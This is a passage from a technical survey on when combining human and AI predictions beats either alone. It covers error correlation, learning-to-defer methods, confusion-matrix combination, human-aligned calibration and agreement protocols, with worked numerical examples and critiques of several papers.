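Amin and colleagues distinguish four regimes, all of which appear here. With three clues, the AI's advice makes the human worse (impairment). With six, the assisted human beats both the human alone and the AI alone (complementarity). With nine, the assisted human still beats the unassisted human (augmentation), but the AI alone beats both, so the best choice is automation. The best way to combine the human and the AI is never worse than the better of the two alone, so the human's double counting is the only source of harm.

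If the overlap is below one half, advice always improves on the human alone, however weak the AI. Above one half, advice helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH), which in the table means more than four clues. Complementarity is impossible at any level of AI precision once the overlap reaches 1/2 + τH/[2(τ₀ + τH)], or 0.75 in this example. A doctor and an image classifier that have both learned mainly from the same kind of scan could well be above that threshold, while a doctor who also examines the patient might be below it.

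Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. This requires the AI to find enough clues. With an overlap of 0.2 and the same values of τ₀ and τH, the AI alone overtakes the assisted human only when its precision is about 3.1 times the human's. In their model the AI draws on a limited pool of information, and if the rest exists only in the examination room, the AI may never reach that precision. People can also learn to use the AI differently, since a doctor who knows the overlap can discount the AI's advice accordingly and get the errors in the last column.

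### Uncertainty about the AI's link to the truth

The doctor may not know the overlap, or even how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder study a decision-maker who knows how good the human's predictions are and how they vary with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. This is realistic because a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and compare its predictions with their own at almost no cost, but has to run the experiments to learn the true results.

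Let θ be the truth, h the human's prediction after calibration and s the AI's, all normally distributed with mean zero. Byun and Wilder ask when the prediction h + ws, for some positive weight w, is sure to have a lower squared error than h alone. They describe what the decision-maker knows with two numbers. The smallest covariance that s might have with θ is δ, and the largest covariance that the two agents' errors might have is γ. A sure gain exists if and only if

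γ < δ × Var(h | θ)/Var(h).

Because the covariance between h and s is known, γ and δ determine each other. The proof substitutes one for the other, which reduces the condition to δ > Cov(h, s). This means that, even in the worst case, the AI must covary more with the truth than with the human.

Suppose the truth has variance 1, the human's prediction h has variance 0.5 and an expected squared error of 0.5, and the AI's prediction s has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with h. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the prediction h + 0.1s has an expected squared error of at most 0.49. If that covariance might be only 0.2, no positive weight on s is guaranteed to help, because at 0.2 they all make the prediction worse. The gain in the first case is guaranteed even though the agents' errors can have a positive covariance of up to 0.1. If their errors have zero or negative covariance,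 any positive lower bound on the AI's covariance with the truth is enough to guarantee a gain.

Byun and Wilder prove similar sufficient conditions for deciding whether to invest in a project, and for predictions that aren't normally distributed. A decision-maker who knew all the covariances could use them to choose the weight and its sign, and so wouldn't need such conditions.

All these guarantees compare the combination with the human alone, so they don't establish complementarity. If the AI's covariance with the truth in the example were actually 0.9, h + 0.1s would have an error of 0.39, while the AI alone would have an error of 0.20. The cautious weight keeps the combination from doing worse than the human, but it also excludes most of what a very good AI could add.

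Byun and Wilder then measured how human and AI errors are related in practice. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about future events, the correlation between experts' errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.963. On 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of each effect, the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5-mini was 0.216.

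They also tried to make the model err differently, for example by asking it to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason differently from the human forecasters. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset made the correlation negative. In that case, they asked the model to choose a forecast opposite to what typical forecasters would say, which lowered the correlation on the survey experiments to −0.338. The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined error fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the calibrated human predictions alone.

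The figure of 0.963 needs some caution. The error of a yes-or-no forecast is usually the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters, so two people who always say 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors even if they have never shared any information. The two independent agents above, who give 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, have an error correlation of 0.66 by this measure, although combining them raises accuracy by 7.5 points. The ForecastBench data are also odd. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Telling the model to be contrarian cut its error to 0.216. Either the forecasts were often badly wrong or the outcomes were miscoded. The survey experiments are better evidence, and in them the correlation was modest and combining brought a small gain even without special prompts.

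A relation between errors measured on one topic may not hold for another. Byun and Wilder fitted a weighted combination on nine of the ten survey topics and tested it on the tenth. When the tenth was immigration attitudes, the squared error was 0.0029, about six times that of a combination fitted on the same topic. On several other topics, the two approaches had almost the same error.

### Is there a correlation above which nothing helps?

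Conditions like Byun and Wilder's allow gains when errors are positively correlated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, has a much more pessimistic theorem. According to this theorem, some rule based on the two agents' answers and confidence scores can beat the better agent if and only if the error correlation is below a threshold. For two equally good agents near chance level, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. In the paper's example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.80 supposedly can't improve by using any such rule.

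Guo, Wu and Yiu's own model is enough to test this. Each agent receives an internal signal that is normally distributed, with a higher mean for positives than for negatives. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the agent's discriminability. The agent's confidence score always rises with the signal, so a rule that uses the scores can recover the signals. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) credits French (1981) and Lindley (1982) with similar models of expert judgment, in which experts' log-odds are normally distributed.

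From here on, let a be the discriminability of the better agent and b that of the weaker one. Suppose the signals are jointly normal, with correlation r once we fix the true answer. The best rule weights the signals in the proportion a − rb to b − ra, and the squared discriminability of the combination is

(a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²).

Subtracting a², the better agent's own value, leaves (b − ra)²/(1 − r²). This can't be negative, and it is zero only when r equals b/a, where the weaker agent adds nothing. At every other correlation below 1, the combination beats the better agent when half of all cases are positive.

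When two agents are equally good, b/a is 1, so combining them helps at every correlation below 1. The table shows the gain when both are 75% accurate. Its second column is the correlation used in the theorem, between one agent being right and the other being right.

| Correlation of signals | Correlation of errors | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 78.2% |
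| 0.80 | 0.57 | 76.1% |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 75.2% |

The two radiologists in the example can therefore improve from 75% to about 75.2%. The claim is false as an impossibility theorem but nearly right as practical advice, because few hospitals would pay for a second reading to gain 0.2 percentage points.

When the agents are unequally accurate, a high correlation between their signals can help more than a moderate one. Suppose their discriminabilities are 2 and 1, which correspond to accuracies of 84.1% and 69.1%. At a signal correlation of 0.5, the weaker agent adds nothing. At 0.8, the best combination is 86.8% accurate, the same as when the signals are uncorrelated. The best rule at 0.8 gives the weaker signal a negative weight, because that signal consists largely of noise that the better agent shares, and subtracting it removes some of that noise. But this works only for someone who knows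 the correlation. At 0.8, the weights that are optimal for independent signals give 80.9% accuracy, which is worse than following the better agent alone.

The clues in Amin and colleagues' model fit the same formula, with τH and τA as the squared discriminabilities. The correlation equals b/a exactly when one agent has seen every clue the other has, so the less informed agent can't help. Correlations above b/a never arise in their model, since they require shared noise that affects the weaker agent more heavily.

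Guo, Wu and Yiu's theorem also contradicts itself. It states that above the threshold every rule's accuracy is at most the better agent's plus a strictly negative amount, which would make every rule worse than the better agent. But it also notes that always following the better agent matches that agent's accuracy. For two agents of accuracy q, the threshold formula gives q²/(1 − q), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but 2.25 when q is 0.75. No correlation can exceed 1, so by this formula the two radiologists would always be below the threshold. The paper limits the formula to agents near chance level, but it applies the simplified version to agents who are 75% and 80% accurate. It also says that near-perfect agents need errors with almost no correlation, although a threshold equal to accuracy would approach 1 for such agents.

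The paper's data fit a gradual decline better than a hard limit. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, those below the estimated threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better member. Those above it gained 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. That interval is equally compatible with no gain and with the small gains that the normal model predicts for highly correlated errors.

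## Guarantees learned from cases with known outcomes

Without known outcomes, a guarantee has to rest on the worst case or on assumptions about the human and the AI. A hospital that has both the predictions and the true answers for a set of past patients can instead estimate the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes. Chance affects any estimate from a limited number of cases, so these guarantees come with a margin and a confidence level.

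### Choosing the best of several rules

In the simplest method, the hospital writes down K candidate rules before looking at any outcomes. These should include "always follow the human" and "always follow the AI", and might include averaging or the either-party rule. The hospital then applies every rule to n past cases, drawn at random from the population it will treat, and adopts the rule that gets the most cases right.

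Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. For a single rule, the probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one of K rules is at most K times as large. Setting 2K exp(−2nt²) equal to 0.05 gives

t = √(ln(40K)/(2n)).

With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy is then within t of the true accuracy. At worst, the adopted rule's measured accuracy is t too high and the best candidate's is t too low, so the adopted rule is at most 2t less accurate than the best candidate. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

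| Candidate rules | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 16 (every rule for two yes-or-no answers) | 11.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (every rule for ten possible probabilities each) | 38.2 | 12.1 | 3.8 |

Adding a few candidates weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the guarantee depends on K only through its logarithm. The last row shows how much learning the whole joint distribution weakens it, since choosing the more common outcome for each of the 100 possible pairs amounts to choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

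Because both individuals are candidates, the adopted rule is at most 2t less accurate than the better of them. This holds however their errors are correlated, and even if neither is calibrated. No fixed rule can match this guarantee, but the procedure can adopt different rules in different populations. If the adopted rule's measured accuracy exceeds both individuals' by more than 2t, the hospital has also established complementarity with the same confidence.

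The sample has to be representative, and hospital records often aren't. If doctors order a biopsy only when they or the software suspect cancer, the records contain no outcomes for patients whom both cleared, including those whose cancer both missed. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) call this the selective labels problem in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. The guarantee also fails if someone invents a rule to fit the outcomes and then tests it on the same cases.

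### Counting only the disagreements

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary for comparing two rules on the same patients. Only the cases on which two yes-or-no rules disagree can make their accuracies differ, and exactly one rule is right in each of those cases.

Suppose a combination and the AI disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases, and the combination is right on 65 of the 100, so its measured accuracy is 3 points higher. If the two were equally accurate, the disagreements would split like tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.35% of the time. If the hospital had compared nine combinations with the AI, the chance of seeing such a split by luck in any of them would still be about 3%. With Hoeffding's bound, a 3-point lead between two rules would be conclusive only after about 9,700 cases.

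The saving is large in this example because the two rules rarely disagree. If they disagreed on 500 of the 1,000 cases, a 3-point lead would be a split of 265 to 235, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

### Learning which cases to hand over

Unlike a fixed rule, which uses only the two predictions, deferral can also use the case itself. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a rejector, which uses the features of each case to decide whether the human or the classifier will answer. The best possible rejector follows the ideal rule given earlier and picks whoever is more likely to be right on cases with these features. Its accuracy therefore can't be below that of either the human or the best possible classifier.

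The AI's confidence alone isn't enough to decide which cases to hand to a human. For example, an AI might be 70% confident and 70% accurate on two equally common kinds of scan, while radiologists are right on 80% of the first kind and 60% of the second. A rule based only on the AI's confidence must treat both kinds alike, so it is right 70% of the time whether it defers or not. Handing only the first kind to radiologists raises accuracy to 75%.

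The obvious way to learn such a rule is to train the most accurate classifier, then train a second model to predict when the human will be right. Mozannar and Sontag object that this trains the classifier without regard to the human. A simple classifier may lose accuracy on the cases it will have to decide because it is also fitting cases that the human would handle.

An alternative method treats "defer" as an extra answer. The model gives each answer a share, and the shares add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is minus the logarithm of the true answer's share. If the human was right, minus the logarithm of the share for "defer" is added. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the shares become proportional to the probability of each ordinary answer and, for "defer", the probability that the human is right. For example, if a patient has a 70% chance of being ill and the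 human is right on 80% of such patients, the shares for "ill", "healthy" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7:0.3:0.8. The human decides this case because "defer" has the largest share.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many crowdworkers sorted into ten categories. They simulated an annotator by picking one of the crowd's answers at random for each photograph, and these answers were right 95.2% of the time. After learning from the annotator's answers to half of the photographs, the system was right on 96.3% of the other half, compared with 95.1% for a two-stage system.

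A system can be more accurate overall and still treat some groups worse. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often innocent tweets were flagged when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated moderator, but 0.449 for a two-stage system that divided the tweets between them.

### How many cases, and how much computing

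Mozannar and Sontag also prove a finite-sample guarantee. With high probability, the classifier and rejector that together make the fewest errors on n past cases are nearly as accurate as the best pair of the same type, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the permitted rejectors include one that always defers and one that never does, the best pair is at least as accurate as the human alone and any permitted classifier alone. The guarantee therefore resembles the one for K rules, but covers far more candidates.

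Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many cases. In practice, developers minimise a smoother loss, such as the one with the extra answer, because the number of errors is hard to minimise directly. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, show that the guarantee for this loss is weaker, and halving the shortfall can take about sixteen times as many cases. These figures are enough in the worst case, and real problems may need fewer cases. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends such guarantees to several experts, but the bound weakens as more experts are added.

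Human predictions are often scarcer than outcomes. A hospital may have 100,000 scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but a particular radiologist may have read only 1,000 of them. The two-stage approach can train its classifier on all 100,000. In a test by Charusaie and colleagues, it did better than joint training when the human had labelled only a small part of the data.

However, a two-stage system can miss the best division of labour. Charusaie and colleagues prove that for any family of classifiers, there is a population and a human for which the two-stage system is at least 1/(d + 1) less accurate than the best joint system, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with nine features, d is 10, so the gap can be at least nine percentage points. More flexible classifiers have a larger d, and the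 problem matters less for them.

Choosing which cases to show the human can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Charusaie and colleagues describe a method that shows the human only cases on which the remaining hypotheses about the human's errors differ. The number of labels grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, instead of with 1/ε². But the proof assumes that a perfect classifier and rejector exist, and that the features determine exactly when the human errs, which is true of few radiologists.

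Even with enough data, finding the best pair of classifier and rejector can take too long. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs in which both are linear. Without deferral, a computer can quickly find a linear classifier that makes no errors on the data, if one exists. The paper proves that this is no longer true with deferral. Even when a perfect pair exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

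The proof uses a human who always answers no. The system then outputs yes only if the rejector assigns the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs yes. The cases labeled yes therefore form the intersection of two half-spaces, and earlier work had shown that such intersections are hard to learn. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method based on integer programming, but it works only for moderately sized problems.

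A developer therefore can't always obtain the pair that the sample guarantee covers. The hospital can instead treat the finished system as a candidate rule and compare it with "always human" and "always AI" on fresh cases. With these three candidates and 10,000 cases, the margin is 3.1 points, regardless of how the developer trained the system.

### Combining answers with a confusion matrix

Deferral uses only one of the two predictions on each case. The method of Kerrigan and colleagues, introduced earlier as a use of conditional independence, combines both predictions using the AI's calibrated probabilities and the human's confusion matrix, which records how often the human gives each answer for each true answer.

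With two classes and a human who is right on 85% of the positives and 85% of the negatives, the human's answer multiplies the odds of the class they chose by 5.7, as before. The AI can overturn that answer only if its odds for the opposite class are higher than 5.7, which means a confidence above 85%. The method therefore follows the AI when it is more than 85% confident and the human otherwise. The table applies this rule to an AI that is 95% confident on half of the cases and 65% confident on the rest.

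| Share right | AI 95% confident | AI 65% confident | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Human, errors independent | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Combination, errors independent | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Human, same cases hard for both | 97% | 73% | 85% |
| Combination, same cases hard for both | 95% | 73% | 84% |

The combination beats the human by five points if the human's and the AI's errors are independent, but falls one point below the human if the human also struggles with the cases that are hard for the AI. The human's confusion matrix is the same in both situations, so detecting the correlated errors requires a record of both predictions on the same cases.

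The method worked well on photographs. With the CIFAR-10H annotators, the combination was wrong on 2.85% of images, compared with 4.62% for the human and 6.10% for the AI. On ImageNet-16H, a set of deliberately degraded photographs in 16 categories, the error rates were 6.62% for the combination, 9.99% for the human and 11.1% for the AI. Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten images with known answers were enough for the combination to beat both the human and the AI. Ten can be enough because the method starts with the reasonable guess that the human is equally accurate on every class and about as accurate as the AI was in training. Kerrigan and colleagues also found that the human's and the AI's predictions were only weakly dependent in these datasets, which may not be true of medical images.

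The combination's error rate depends on the AI's confidence as well as its accuracy. When Kerrigan and colleagues made an AI's probabilities too extreme without changing its answers, the combination's error rate approached the AI's own, because the human could rarely outweigh the AI. When they made the probabilities too moderate, it approached the human's.

Good calibration can also do harm if the human and the AI rely on the same features. Suppose the AI extracts everything those features reveal and correctly gives a patient a 0.6 probability of being ill. The human sees nothing more and answers "ill". The true probability is still 0.6, but a confusion matrix with 85% accuracy raises the combined estimate to 0.89. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the method double-counts in this way whenever the AI is already the best possible predictor and the human's groups differ in their share of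 positives.

Their experiments fit this explanation. On ImageNet-16H, where the people and the AI saw the same images, the best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combination. It did for skin lesions, where the AI saw a photograph and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. A second model trained on both predictions and the outcomes avoids the double counting because it can learn that the human's answer adds nothing. Both methods can keep the AI's calibration but generally lose the human's, for the reason given earlier.

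### Information that only the human has

Deferral preserves the calibration of both the human and the classifier, because whichever one decides a case uses its own prediction unchanged. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the difficulty lies instead in the rejector. A calibrated rejector is optimal only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases the human should decide from the rest. The more finely the human's skill varies from case to case, the more information about that skill the rejector needs. If the skill varies finely enough, the rejector has to model the human's judgment so closely that the human may be unnecessary.

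More training data can't give the rejector information that only the human has. Suppose many patients have the same scan, and the AI is right on 70% of them. For half of these patients, the medical history is informative and the doctor is right 85% of the time. For the other half it isn't, and the doctor is right 50% of the time. The rejector receives only the scan, and the doctor's average across these patients is 67.5%, so it never defers and the system is right on 70%. Someone who could see which histories were informative would defer to the doctor on the first half and reach 77.5%.

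Asking the doctor for a probability on every case solves the problem in this example. The doctor gives one answer a probability of 0.85 when the history helps and 0.5 when it doesn't, so a rule that follows the doctor only when one answer gets 0.85 also reaches 77.5%. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination more natural than delegation when the human has a lot of private information. But the doctor then has to examine every patient, which is the work deferral was supposed to save.

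Giving the rejector the history would also help, but then the AI could use it too. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information only for cases near the boundary between deferring and not deferring.

### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

Alur and colleagues use past cases to find out where a human's prediction adds information. They start with a class of algorithms, such as all the models a hospital might use, and divide the cases into groups within which none of these algorithms can predict the outcome. Formally, a group is α-indistinguishable if, within the group, the covariance between every algorithm's prediction and the outcome is between −α and α. Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's prediction alone.

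Let C be the covariance between the human's prediction and the outcome within a group. Alur and colleagues prove that for every algorithm f in the class,

squared error of the fitted line ≤ squared error of f − 4C² + 2α.

Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, α is zero, and a doctor says "ill" for 70% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. Every algorithm in the class has a squared error of at least 0.25 on this group. The covariance C is 0.1, so the fitted line has a squared error of at most 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The line predicts 0.7 when the doctor says "ill" and 0.3 otherwise. If the doctor's answers were unrelated to the outcome, the line would be flat and the answers would not affect the prediction.

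The fitted line also can't have a higher squared error than the human, because one possible line leaves the human's prediction unchanged. The method therefore does at least as well as both the human and every algorithm in the class, apart from the 2α and the error in estimating the line. It does strictly better than the algorithms wherever the human's prediction adds information they lack.

In the medical test, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the true answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms detected atelectasis in 148 patients (29.6%), so the algorithms couldn't distinguish between these patients. The rates Alur and colleagues report for this group correspond to the following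 numbers of patients.

| | Right on the 106 with atelectasis | Right on the 42 without | Right on all 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every algorithm on this group. They measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a rescaled covariance that is zero when every patient gets the same answer. The advantage nearly disappears when performance is measured by accuracy. Two radiologists are each right on one more patient than the algorithms, and the third is right on nine fewer.

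The radiologists' answers are still informative. Of the patients for whom radiologist 1 said yes, 79% had atelectasis, compared with 49% of those for whom radiologist 1 said no. That difference hardly matters if doctors treat whenever the probability of atelectasis is above 50%, but it would matter a lot if treatment were worthwhile only above 60%. The radiologists saw only the X-rays in this test, so doctors who had also examined the patients might have added more information.

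Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two of four other conditions, and had too few patients to draw conclusions about the remaining two.

### When the cases, the AI or the human changes

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the recorded ones. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes this assumption precise. In its method, a human proposes a set of possible answers, and an algorithm adds some and removes others. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that the recorded and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A second version of the method handles cases that arrive one at a time.

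A small change in the patients weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. If a hospital chose among ten rules using 10,000 cases, the adopted rule is at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best of the ten. If 5% of future patients are of an entirely new kind and the rest are like the old ones, the adopted rule could be wrong on every patient of the new kind while another rule is right on all of them, so the margin grows to about 8.3 points.

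A change in the base rate can reverse the best answer to a pair of predictions. Suppose a pair occurs in 4% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. If half of all patients are ill, 80% of those with this pair are ill, and the best answer is yes. In a screening programme where 10% are ill, only 31% of those with this pair are ill, and the best answer is no. If nothing else has changed, the hospital can work out the new best answer from its old records and the new base rate.

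A software update can alter the joint distribution even if the AI's accuracy stays the same, and this can change which rule is better, as in the ten invented cases at the start. The hospital can check an update without collecting new outcomes by running the new version on the stored scans and comparing the rules again. This works only if the recorded human predictions came from people who hadn't seen the old version's output.

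Stored scans are less useful when the human's accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rejector trained on the average of these rates sends radiologists too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning. Seeing the AI's output can also change how people perform.

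Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that considers the time and the human's recent record. In one test, a simulated human's accuracy followed that of a real CIFAR-10H annotator, which dropped sharply partway through the session. Ordinary deferral was right on 90.4% of images and the new system on 93.7%. When they replayed the annotator's 200 actual answers, the gain was 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 6.0. They also found gains on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, but they exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to distinguish.

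Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Without any feedback on the annotator's recent answers, the system was still right on 93.3% of images. Feedback mattered more when the human departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it gets no data showing whether the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check, which means sometimes giving a patient to the doctor when the doctor seems more likely than the AI to be wrong.

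## Guarantees when the human and the AI respond to each other

When the doctor sees the AI's prediction before deciding, the doctor's own prediction may depend on it. A doctor who would have put a patient at 0.7 may settle on 0.45 after seeing the AI's 0.2. If the hospital then averages 0.45 and 0.2, the result is 0.325, which gives the AI three quarters of the weight instead of half. The average still can't have a higher squared error than the worse of the two predictions being averaged. But one of these is now the doctor's adjusted prediction, which may be worse than the original, and records of unaided doctors can't rule this out. A guarantee therefore requires either conditions on how people respond to the AI or data on their actual responses.

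### Confidence that people can use

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a rational user sometimes cannot make the best possible use of an AI's confidence, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and positives become more common as the user's own confidence rises. They assume that a rational user who answers yes at some pair of confidences also answers yes whenever both the user's confidence and the AI's are at least as high. Rules with this property are called monotone, and in some populations every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule.

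The table uses the smallest example in their proof, with invented shares of 20% and 80%.

| Human | AI | Cases | Positive | Right: best rule | Right: best monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 |

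Both agents are calibrated, and each alone is right on 36 cases. To get 48 right, a user whose own confidence is 0.6 must answer yes when the AI's confidence is 0.4 and no when it is 0.5. Few people would think to switch from yes to no as the AI's confidence rises. A monotone user, who never does this, still beats both agents here but misses half of the available gain.

The problem disappears if the AI's confidence is aligned with the human's, meaning that the share of positives never falls when both confidences rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a developer can align the two by calibrating the AI separately at each level of human confidence. In the table, when the human's confidence is 0.6, calibration changes the AI's confidence from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.5 to 0.2. Once the other levels are calibrated too, the AI gives only 0.2 or 0.8, and a user who follows it gets all 48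 right.

For this correction, the AI needs the human's confidence before it can give its own number, and the developer needs outcomes for past cases at every confidence level. The corrected number already includes whatever the human's stated confidence reveals, so the human's final decision adds nothing unless the human knows more than that confidence conveys. Alignment alone requires only that the pairs be in the right order, and it can be approximate. If the share of positives never falls by more than α when both confidences rise, some monotone rule is at most 2.5α less accurate than the best rule, or five percentage points for α = 0.02.

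The user still has to find that rule. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that alignment makes this easier. If the user has three levels of confidence and the AI has 100 possible outputs, there are 300 combinations, and without alignment the user may have to learn what to decide for each one separately. With perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only three cut-offs in the AI's output, one for each level of their own confidence. The result assumes that the user learns the outcome of every case, whatever they decided.

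The evidence that alignment helps in practice is modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, scoring how well each set of predictions ranked positives above negatives. People who had seen the AI's advice outscored the AI only at recognising cities, where alignment was best, by 84.7% to 84.4%. They trailed the AI by 4.7 points at dating paintings, where alignment was second best, but by only 0.1 points at guessing incomes from census data, where it was worst. Four tasks with this pattern can't establish that better alignment improved people's scores.

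*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's probability. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. But biasing the cards also changed the evidence people had. When the experimenters left the cards alone and realigned only the AI's probabilities, the gain was about two points.

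### Exchanging predictions until they agree

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) study conversations between a human and an AI that go beyond a single look at the AI's prediction. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree about a probability if each one's estimate is common knowledge between them. Collina and colleagues build on this theorem, replacing perfect rationality with a form of calibration.

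Each day, the human and the AI predict the outcome of one case. The AI gives a probability, the human replies with another, the AI revises its own, and so on until two successive predictions differ by less than a chosen ε. Both then learn the outcome. They exchange only probabilities, not the scan or the patient's history.

The protocol requires conversation calibration, which means that each prediction is cross-calibrated with respect to the partner's previous one. Suppose that on 100 days the AI opens with 0.4 and the human replies 0.7. Conversation calibration requires the outcome to be positive on 70 of those days. The AI's average squared error is then 0.30 and the human's is 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between their predictions.

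A reply that moves the prediction by at least ε lowers the average squared error on those days by at least ε². If the two still disagree on more than a share δ of all days, that round lowers the average over all days by at least ε²δ. Squared error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. By then, the two have reached agreement on at least a share 1 − δ of days.

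For ε = δ = 0.1, the human's and the AI's predictions come within 0.1 of each other in at most 1,000 rounds on at least 90% of days. If more than 10% of conversations continue past a given round, that round lowers the average squared error by at least 0.001. Real conversations could be far shorter. If the opening prediction is calibrated, its average squared error is at most 0.25, so the same argument lowers the bound to about 250 rounds.

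The bound assumes perfect calibration. With limited data, Collina and colleagues double the permitted number of rounds, and their guarantee requires a number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³). That expression is a billion for these values and about two million for ε = δ = 0.2. These figures are sufficient even in the worst case, and easier problems may need far fewer days, but two million is still more patients than any doctor sees.

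The guarantee compares the final predictions with the AI's opening prediction and the human's first reply, not with what the human would have predicted alone. It therefore still holds when a human always repeats a calibrated AI's opening prediction. This human satisfies conversation calibration and the two agree at once, but whatever the human knew is lost.

People may find it easier to exchange recommended decisions than probabilities. Collina and colleagues prove that agreement then takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the values above, where agreement means that each side considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best. But the two can agree on a poor decision. Shi and colleagues, whose definition of cross-calibration appeared earlier, give an example with three random signs, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1. The probability of a positive is

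0.5 + 0.2b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.1b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the AI sees the first and third signs and the human sees the second. If the signs are +1, −1 and +1, the AI starts by reporting a probability of 0.70. The human, who would have said 0.5 alone, infers that the first sign is +1 and replies 0.55. The AI then infers that the second sign is −1 and gives 0.45, the correct probability, so the answer changes from yes to no. If they exchange only yes or no, both say yes in every round. Over all combinations of signs, exchanging probabilities raises accuracy from the AI's 70% to 72.5%, while exchanging only yes or no leaves it at 70%.

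### Matching a predictor with everyone's information

The human and the AI can agree without combining their information, even when they exchange probabilities. In the earlier example with two coins, both give 0.5 and agree immediately, although their combined information would have given them the answer.

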